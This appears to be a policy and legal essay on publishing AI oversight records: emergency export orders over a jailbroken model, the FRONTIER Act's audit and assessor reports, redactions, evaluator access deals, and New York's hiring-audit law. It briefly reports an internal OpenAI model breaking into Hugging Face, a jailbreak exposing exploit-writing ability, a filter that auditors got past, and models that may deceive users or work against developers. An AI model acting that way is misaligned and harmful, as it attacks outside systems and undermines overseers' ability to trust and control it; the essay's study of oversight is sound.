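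The concern about Fable came from outside the government. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Amazon researchers found the jailbreak method. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites reports that an American company took the matter to senior officials. The officials feared that the jailbreak exposed Fable's ability to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them.

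The legal basis was new too. The letter relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never treated a model itself as a controlled item. The department had also said, in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, that using software remotely was not an export. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Legion has staff in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5.

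On June 26, a second letter allowed selected trusted partners to use Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the department withdrew the controls on June 30 and Anthropic restored access on July 1. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the remedy was a single filter against the method Amazon's researchers had found. It also reports that CAISI, the federal testing centre, reviewed the safeguards first.

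The episode lasted 19 days. If the department had opened a 30-day comment period on June 12, it would have closed on July 12, eleven days after the models came back, so an ordinary comment procedure would have been too slow to help decide whether to switch them off. If the danger was real, waiting for comments would also have been reckless.

A docket opened afterwards could still have been useful because the government published so little. Commerce normally keeps such letters private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) criticized private, one-off orders for leaving the industry and the public "in the dark" about the threat. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that even when the controls ended, it was not immediately clear why officials had changed their minds.

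| Subject | What the public learned | What a later docket could have added |
|---|---|---|
| The June 12 letter | Anthropic's account and lawyers' summaries | The official text and the evidence behind it |
| Amazon's findings | A brief description of the method | The full results, without the working prompts |
| Access for trusted partners | That some organisations had it | How officials chose them |
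| The new filter | That CAISI reviewed the safeguards | How often the method worked before and after |
| The end of the controls | The date | The reasons, and any promises Anthropic made |

Outsiders could also have helped settle the main factual dispute. Anthropic said that competing models could do the same thing, and any competent security researcher with access to GPT-5.5 could have tested that. Customers could have described how the shutdown affected them. The answers would have mattered beyond this case because there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others then began writing their own standard. A public file on the first big case would have given everyone else something to check that standard against.

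Another dispute between Anthropic and the government shows what an official record can reveal. In February and March the administration labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and the government had to submit the record behind those actions. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called that record "slim". The public learned this only because Anthropic had good lawyers and went to court.

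### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would explicitly authorize the Secretary of Commerce to do what the department did in June, but with more procedure. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of incident, such as a cyberattack.

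The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would have to describe the source of the risk, the conditions for lifting it, and any corrective action that would remove the danger. Anthropic complained that it had received no such details in June.

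The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request. For the hearing, the Secretary would hand over all the information behind the order and would have to show that adequate evidence supported it. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with a written finding setting out the facts and reasons. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding.

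These protections are good for developers but offer the public less. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind an order, and explain any redactions. The bill doesn't require publication of provisional orders, though four congressional committees would receive a copy within three days. If a provisional order lapsed, the public might never hear of it from the government. Outsiders would have no right to comment or take part in the hearing.

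On the June timetable, a provisional order would have covered the whole episode. Anthropic would have had until June 22 to request a hearing, and a decision might not have come until late July. When the Secretary lifted the order on June 30, the written decision to rescind it would have been published with redactions, so the public would have learned why the restrictions ended. If the Secretary had let the order expire instead, there would have been no written decision to publish.

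A customer such as Legion would have been worse off. Except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so if no final order followed, they would never hear most legal objections to the provisional order. The federal district court in Washington would review final orders and could overturn any that were arbitrary or unlawful. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

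The bill would also make section 8 the government's only means of restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This seems to respond to the events of June, but it may not prevent a repeat. Officials could argue that an export order rests on a different ground, such as the risk that a foreign intelligence service will use the model. They would then not have to publish what section 8 requires.

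Two small changes would help the public without slowing the response to an emergency. The Secretary could publish a redacted version of each provisional order when it ends. A final order lasts 90 days, so the Secretary could also take public comments for 30 of those days before deciding whether to renew it.

### Objections to deployment dockets

Of the objections to public comment, delay would matter most to companies. A two-month review before every big release would cost a developer sales, and competitors would learn from the notice what was coming. Some of that delay already exists, because the unpublished White House framework lets the government have a model for up to 30 days before anyone else. A comment period could run during those weeks if the developer was willing to announce the model early.

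Alternatively, the agency could take comments after release. The docket would open the day Alder released Heron, and the agency would decide within a few months whether to add conditions. American agencies sometimes issue rules this way when they are in a hurry. Taking comments after release suits a model that customers reach through Alder's own servers, because Alder can change or withdraw it. It would help little with a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies. A legislature might sensibly require comments before a release of weights and allow them afterwards for everything else.

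Security is a good reason to withhold parts of a file and, in a real emergency, to act before telling anyone, but it is a weaker reason to have no file at all. On the day of the withdrawal, Anthropic described the disputed method in one sentence on its website, and the government still found it safe to let the models return.

Machine-written comments are a newer problem. Investigators for New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in a 2017 federal proceeding on internet rules were fake, and that one college student used software to submit more than 7 million of them. Staff could at least group near-identical messages, but a current language model can write thousands of comments that all look different, each with a plausible technical claim that someone has to check. An agency could require verified names, count arguments instead of letters, and promise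 a detailed answer only to comments with evidence its staff can reproduce. These rules would burden ordinary people somewhat, though less than the nuclear hearing rules do.

Rivals might also abuse the process. A competitor could file objections just to delay Heron, or large labs could press for requirements that only they can afford. A frontier AI bill before the US Congress in 2024 included a warning that new requirements should not "bar new entrants". The model bill would let officials consider an applicant's reputation, and Mowshowitz worries that they could use this to favour companies they like and shut out newcomers.

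But companies can already lobby officials in private. The June withdrawal began with a report from Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and also builds its own models. No public evidence suggests a bad motive. In a docket, Amazon's report would have carried its name and a date, and Anthropic could have responded to the evidence rather than to an official's spoken summary of it. Publishing the reasons for decisions would also make favouritism easier to spot, since a rejected newcomer could compare its file with a larger company's. On this point, the present system's secrecy seems worse than the risk of a few obstructive comments.

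The legal objection is harder to assess. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 model bill an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. His objection applies to the power to refuse a release, whether or not the public can comment. Supporters who want to avoid this objection could open a docket when the government tests a model and close it with a published assessment instead of a permit.

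### What carries over from nuclear licensing

The comparison with nuclear power is strongest on industry size. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* argues that frontier training is expensive, measurable and hard to hide, and that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods it considers has six to 59 manufacturers. An agency could therefore run a full docket for each of the few new frontier models that appear in a year.

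Most of the paperwork for licensing a reactor would also work for software, including a numbered file, fixed versions of each document, written questions from staff, explained redactions and a reasoned decision. Nuclear regulators hold one proceeding before construction and another before operation, which resembles the model bill's separate permits for training and deployment.

The nuclear rules on who may demand a hearing would need changes to work for AI models. They favour people who live near the reactor, but the people Heron might harm, through its own mistakes or by helping a criminal attack their computers, could live anywhere. A law could let anyone comment and reserve hearings for people with reproducible evidence, wherever they live. That would admit the expert in Boston whom the nuclear rules exclude.

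Nuclear timetables also depend on a design that changes slowly. The NRC took almost 22 months to review the Kemmerer reactor, which may then run for decades. A model would probably be obsolete by the end of such a review. Engineers can calculate much of what will happen in a reactor accident from the design, while a developer has to train a model before finding out what it does. An AI docket would therefore have to begin later, move faster and stay open after release. If Alder added a filter like the one that ended the June dispute, it could log the change and its test results in the existing file instead of applying again.

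Enforcement also depends on location. An inspector can visit a reactor and order its owner to shut it down. An agency can also order a developer to shut down a model on its servers, as events in June showed, but a downloaded model can run on machines the agency does not know about. The FRONTIER Act would extend an emergency order to modified versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, but the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

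The Atomic Energy Act is the basis for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public hearings, but *Governing AI R&D* cites it as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research. If a legislature copied only the Act's secrecy rules, officials would have a detailed file on each model, but the public would have no more information than it has now.

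## Publishing summaries of third-party audits

The FRONTIER Act would require outside examinations of large AI developers, but it would give the public no say over the release of a particular model. Auditors would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own frontier AI framework. At least every six months, an independent verification organization (IVO) would also judge whether the very largest developers' safeguards were good enough. After each examination, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

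### The yearly audit

Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted records, inspect systems and question staff, though the developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents at the developer's premises and take no copies.

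The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with its framework and explains any material deviations. The report also covers the developer's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for the framework have the power to enforce it. It lists the people who did the work, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they saw.

The developer must post a "high-level summary" and the redacted copy on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. The bill does not specify who writes the summary, so Alder, the fictional maker of Heron, could write its own. The bill's ban on knowingly false statements covers model reports but not audit summaries, although general laws against deceiving consumers and investors would still apply.

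A developer must hire its first auditor within a year of enactment or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later, and must then hire one every year. But the bill sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the 30-day publication period starts only when the developer receives the report, so a slow audit would delay publication. The first auditor might also have little to check, since the developer's framework is due on the same day as the hiring deadline.

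### The assessment every six months

An IVO has the harder task of assessing whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. The assessment also covers models the developer uses only internally.

Suppose Alder has grown big enough to need an IVO, which delivers a report on March 1.

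| Deadline | Step | Who receives the document |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The IVO delivers its full report | The Under Secretary and Alder |
| March 15 | Alder describes how it will make the recommended changes | The IVO |
| March 22 | The IVO gives its opinion on whether those changes are adequate | Alder |
| March 31 | Alder files a post-assessment report with the key findings and the IVO's opinion | The Under Secretary |
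| March 31 | Alder publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report | The public |

The public would therefore see the IVO's criticisms but not necessarily its opinion of Alder's response. If the IVO later decides that a favourable finding no longer holds, perhaps because Heron has gained a new ability, it must send a supplemental report to Alder and the Under Secretary within seven days. The duty to publish does not cover supplemental reports, so Alder could leave the favourable summary on its website until the next regular report, up to six months later.

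An IVO would have good reason to record its concerns in writing. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. It would face less pressure from lawsuits, because the bill protects IVOs from nearly all claims over catastrophic harm except those for wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone.

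The public would wait a long time for the first of these summaries. Very large developers would get a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with capacity to take the work, and the bill sets no deadline for that first licence. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027 and the first licence came a year later, the first report might not be due until the end of 2029.

### What companies may redact

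In both kinds of report, a developer may redact trade secrets, details of its cybersecurity or "risk-prevention mechanisms", and anything whose publication would endanger public safety or national security. In an IVO report it may also redact personal information, and in an audit report, anything that another law requires it to withhold. It must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal.

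The limits on redaction are tighter for IVO reports, which a developer may redact only as far as "reasonably necessary". The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general can ask for a review of a redaction they think is too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide and may read the full text in private. The rules for yearly audits include neither the "reasonably necessary" condition nor a review procedure.

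Members of the public cannot ask for a review of either report. A researcher who suspected that Alder had hidden an embarrassing result could ask a state attorney general for help. The bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to publish the outcome of a review, so outsiders might not know whether one had taken place.

Officials would receive the full IVO report on the same day as Alder. Their access to the yearly audit report is less clear, because one clause gives them access only to the redacted version, while another requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under the same section to send the Under Secretary a complete copy. Alder might argue that the clause written specifically for audits should prevail.

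A FOIA request would rarely supply the missing information. Section 5(r) exempts the IVO reports, summaries and supporting materials that reach the Under Secretary. It does not specifically cite Exemption 3, but its meaning is plain enough that a court would probably apply the exemption anyway. Section 5(r) does not cover the yearly audits, so a journalist could request a complete copy if Commerce held one. Alder could rely on *Argus Leader* to oppose that request.

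State attorneys general who opt in would also receive IVO reports. Section 5(r) covers only material given to the Under Secretary, and only under the federal public records law, so someone might instead request the reports under a state's public records law. Many of those laws have their own exemptions for trade secrets and investigations.

### One finding in three versions

Suppose the yearly auditor discovers that Alder released an update to Heron before it had finished testing it.

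| Version | How it describes the finding |
|---|---|
| Full report | Alder's framework requires nine biological weapons tests before any update. Alder released Heron 1.3 on May 14 after six. The product chief overruled the safety lead, who wanted to wait. The last test, on June 2, showed that Heron could correct a procedure for growing a named virus in 31 of 50 attempts, up from 12 in the previous version. Alder added a filter, which the auditors got past in four of 60 attempts, using a method the report describes. |
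| Redacted report | Alder's framework requires nine biological weapons tests before any update. Alder released Heron 1.3 on May 14 after six. *(Removed: risk-prevention mechanisms.)* The last test, on June 2, showed that Heron could *(removed: public safety)*. Alder added a filter, which the auditors got past *(removed: risk-prevention mechanisms)*. |
| Summary | Alder substantially complied with its framework. The auditors noted one deviation in the timing of tests, which Alder has addressed. |

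Every sentence of the summary is arguably true, but its readers would not learn that customers had used the update for 19 days before testing ended, or that the tests concerned biological weapons. The redacted report is much more useful, and a reader could work out the 19 days by comparing the dates.

Alder was right to remove the name of the virus and the way around the filter. Removing the success rates is harder to justify, because publishing them would show how serious the lapse was without teaching anyone how to grow a virus. The worst redaction is the argument between the two managers. Alder could claim that its approval process is a risk-prevention mechanism, a term the bill doesn't define, but publishing the passage would embarrass Alder without helping an attacker. The Under Secretary could use the power to set redaction standards to define the term more narrowly.

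Congress could improve the summary more simply by having the auditor write it and requiring it to list every material deviation with its date.

### Audit duties in the states

Much of the FRONTIER Act's audit section resembles California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. From 2026, SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. As under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would have assessed the company's internal controls, including the power of its senior staff. Developers would have had to publish a redacted report, but not a summary, and keep the full report for as long as the model was available plus five years. The state attorney general could have read the full report on request, but the public could not have obtained it under California's records law.

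Newsom's main objection was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used. SB 53, the law California passed a year later, does not require audits. Large developers must report how much third parties were involved in their risk assessments, so a company that used none can comply by disclosing that.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a survey by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, reports that the law requires frontier developers to have independent audits every year and sets rules on the auditors' access, how long companies keep the results and what they publish. This gives the public a legal route to audit findings without relying on Congress.

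California and Virginia have worked on the supply of auditors instead. California's SB 813 has a state agency bring together working groups to set standards for IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directed a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law, which the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider in early 2027. None of the three requires developers to publish anything, but they could make published summaries more credible, since readers would know that the auditor had met some standard.

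If the FRONTIER Act displaced SB 315, as its sponsors intend, Illinois residents would have to rely on the federal rules, which are permissive about redactions in yearly audits.

### Labs and evaluators negotiate over publication

Federal law does not require AI labs to admit evaluators, but several now do so voluntarily. Much of what the public learns depends on the contracts between labs and evaluators. For example, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

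In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had meanwhile sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

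The fear is reasonable, since the same few organisations evaluate several competing labs. But it causes trouble because, according to another of Reuters' sources, the information a lab most wants to protect is often what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a new training method might be both a valuable secret and the reason a model has started to deceive its users.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays that Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control on October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports,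 and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

Funding can also bias audit summaries. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, though it has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a federal clearinghouse that would collect fees from the industry, accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Auditors would then have less reason to soften a summary to be hired again. The FRONTIER Act instead lets the developer choose its auditor and IVO.

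### Anthropic's terms for METR

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator that had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR staff can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are meant to read that material on the public's behalf and share reasoned conclusions.

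METR had already criticized its host in May, when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, METR found that a staff survey was too small and too coarsely worded to reveal much about overall risk.

The first big test of the October terms came on November 5, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But the study also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other developers move faster.

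METR was able to disclose that these redactions mattered, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of four labs, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. Readers can therefore tell that the November findings rest much more on trust. The FRONTIER Act gives outside examiners no similar opportunity, because they finish their reports before the developer redacts them. Congress could let the auditor or IVO add a paragraph to the public copy saying whether the redactions make it misleading.

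METR's access also exposed a difference between the public and private versions of an Anthropic document, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. The public statement was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

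That matters because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the models it had in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Readers with only the company's account would probably have concluded that the models had not crossed it.

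In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic about its redactions. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied for the company on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declining to give the committee either the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off.

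### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has described its contract in the most useful detail of the four.

Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, reviewing the company's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves each staff member but does not pay Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce controls the text of its report, while OpenAI may see it in advance and request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether those restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's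 board will receive a complete copy of the report.

The contract also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce's staff will have access to at least one. An internal model caused the Hugging Face break-in, so this restriction leaves out some of the most important cases. The FRONTIER Act would be stronger here, because an IVO's assessment would have to cover internal use and the developer could redact only on the permitted grounds.

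Six staff from Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI looking at training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers employee-level access in September. NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot appears much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access falls short of that level. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't keep Altman's promise.

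Limits on auditors' access can affect whether their findings are right, as well as how much of them the public sees. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small models and tested whether an auditor could tell when a developer had passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Access to the model's internal workings was decisive for this task, but more test data and computing power helped more in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. A summary should therefore state what the auditors could examine, since a clean result means less if they saw only the answers the company chose to show them.

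### Trade secrets as property

A law requiring these publications could face constitutional challenges. One argument is that trade secrets are property, so a government that publishes them must compensate their owners.

The main case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide makers had to give safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency, which could disclose some of it and use it to evaluate competitors' products. The Supreme Court agreed that Monsanto's trade secrets were property under the Fifth Amendment, but held that compensation depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law promised confidentiality, so publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978, the law openly allowed disclosure, so a company that still chose to submit data in order to sell pesticides had accepted those terms.

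A legislature can therefore avoid much of the problem by stating in advance what it will publish. The FRONTIER Act goes further by letting developers redact trade secrets themselves. Property disputes would arise mostly if the Under Secretary rejected a redaction or Congress later decided to publish reports that companies had filed under a promise of secrecy.

Later cases give lawmakers slightly less reason to rely on *Monsanto*. In 2002, a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette companies' ingredient lists public, because the state could not demand valuable secrets merely in return for letting the companies keep selling a lawful product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special privilege that the government could grant in exchange for property. The Court distinguished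 the pesticide law in *Monsanto* because it dealt with a dangerous product and information about its hazards. A frontier model that could help someone make a weapon seems closer to the pesticides in *Monsanto* than to the raisins in *Horne*, at least for the risks that the FRONTIER Act covers.

A confidential filing rarely raises this problem, because a trade secret keeps its value if the official who reads it doesn't disclose it. Property law therefore gives legislators a reason to collect information for the government but withhold it from the public.

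### Compelled speech

Companies can also argue that a duty to publish violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisement, the government has been able to require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the requirement has a reasonable purpose and is not too burdensome. The government usually needs a much stronger justification to compel other speech.

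In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states found that parts of a California transparency law probably violated the First Amendment. They required big social media companies to report to the state on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they dealt with such posts. The court found that these requirements pushed companies to take a position on controversial subjects in terms the state had chosen. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

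The same court had reached a similar result a few weeks earlier in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required websites to write reports on how their services might harm children. The state could demand the reports but had to keep them confidential. The court held that forcing a company to give its opinion on such harms was still compelled speech. A filing requirement can therefore raise a speech problem even when confidentiality solves the property problem.

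xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has used both arguments against AB 2013, California's training-data law. The law requires developers to publish a general description of the data behind their models, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted material. xAI sued in December 2025, claiming that the law would take its trade secrets and compel it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge in California declined to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The decision was preliminary, and the case does not appear to have reached a final judgment by early December.

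### Why facts are easier to defend than opinions about risk

A registry entry with Heron's release date and training compute would fit the lenient test quite well. Alder could hardly call the compute figure a controversial opinion, though it might object that the figure is a secret. The yearly audit is a little harder to defend because deciding whether Alder "substantially complied" involves judgment. But the auditor compares Alder's conduct with promises Alder wrote itself, and much of the answer depends on facts such as whether Alder ran nine tests or six.

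The IVO must decide whether Heron's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and experts disagree sharply about that. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and that companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that an outsider could simply check. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds little agreement about the main risks and how they might arise. Alder's lawyers would quote such passages to argue that a published verdict on Heron is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

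They could also cite *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), from the federal appeals court in Washington. A federal rule required companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If a company could not rule this out, it had to state on its website that the products had "not been found to be" conflict free. The court struck down the required statement but left the duty to investigate and report in place.

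The government could reply that the IVO forms the opinion, that Alder is free to post a rebuttal beside it, and that public companies have published their auditors' opinions for decades. It could also argue that the risks at issue, such as weapons and cyberattacks, are closer to product safety than to a political argument about hate speech. A court may well accept these arguments, though catastrophic risk assessment lacks the detailed common standards that accounting has.

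Cotra's point about immature methods also supports publishing test results and dates, which would inform the public better than a verdict alone. Readers who see that Heron corrected the virus procedure in 31 of 50 attempts can disagree with the IVO about what that means, but if they see only that Heron's safeguards are "acceptable", they have to accept the judgment or ignore it. Publishing the results and dates would also usually be easier to defend in court.

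Congress could avoid most of the compelled-speech problem by having the Commerce Department publish the IVO's report instead of making Alder do it. The department would already have the full text, and the First Amendment does not stop the government from expressing its own views or publishing those of an assessor. Officials would first have to remove real trade secrets, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with reactor applications, and Congress would have to narrow the FOIA exemption in section 5(r). The public would then have an official copy that Alder could not change or remove.

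## What happened when other laws required published audits

New York City, the European Union and the US accounting regulator all have rules that make some results of outside examinations public, and the rules are old enough for researchers to have checked what the public learned. The New York and EU laws require companies to hire an auditor and publish the findings. The accounting regulator inspects firms itself and keeps some of its criticism private for at least a year.

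### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or selects people for jobs and promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, the public can read a summary of the results, and candidates have received notice.

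The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though anyone who wanted to sue could use that ratio as evidence.

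For the study *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for these audits in autumn 2023 as if they were applying for jobs. Researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers, mainly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about any missed audits, which turned up two more.

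In the full sample, 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so the rates could differ for shops or warehouses.

These figures don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same program and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs one, and outsiders can't check that decision. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might consider itself exempt, might have posted an audit where the students didn't look, or might be breaking the law.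 The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The audits that employers published looked surprisingly good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several audit firms also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. That could be rational, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Employers hiding their worst results would produce this pattern, though the interviews don't prove that they did.

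Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection, with less favorable results. By November 2024 they had spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports that covered 116 audits, and 53 percent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. In 83 percent, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. This missing data can change the result greatly. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, it selected only 40 of 150 women, and the ratio falls to 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the ratio rises to 1.2.

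Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is the extreme case, in which all the missing applicants belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure would drop to 28 percent.

Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The rules allow invented test data when there are too few real applicants, and some auditors used a random number generator to produce the scores. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer could in theory post an audit that included none of its own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

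The city keeps no central collection of audits. Employers and auditors sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report vanished before Gerchick and colleagues had saved it properly. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other 12 employers may have stopped using the software, stopped auditing it, or moved the report to another page.

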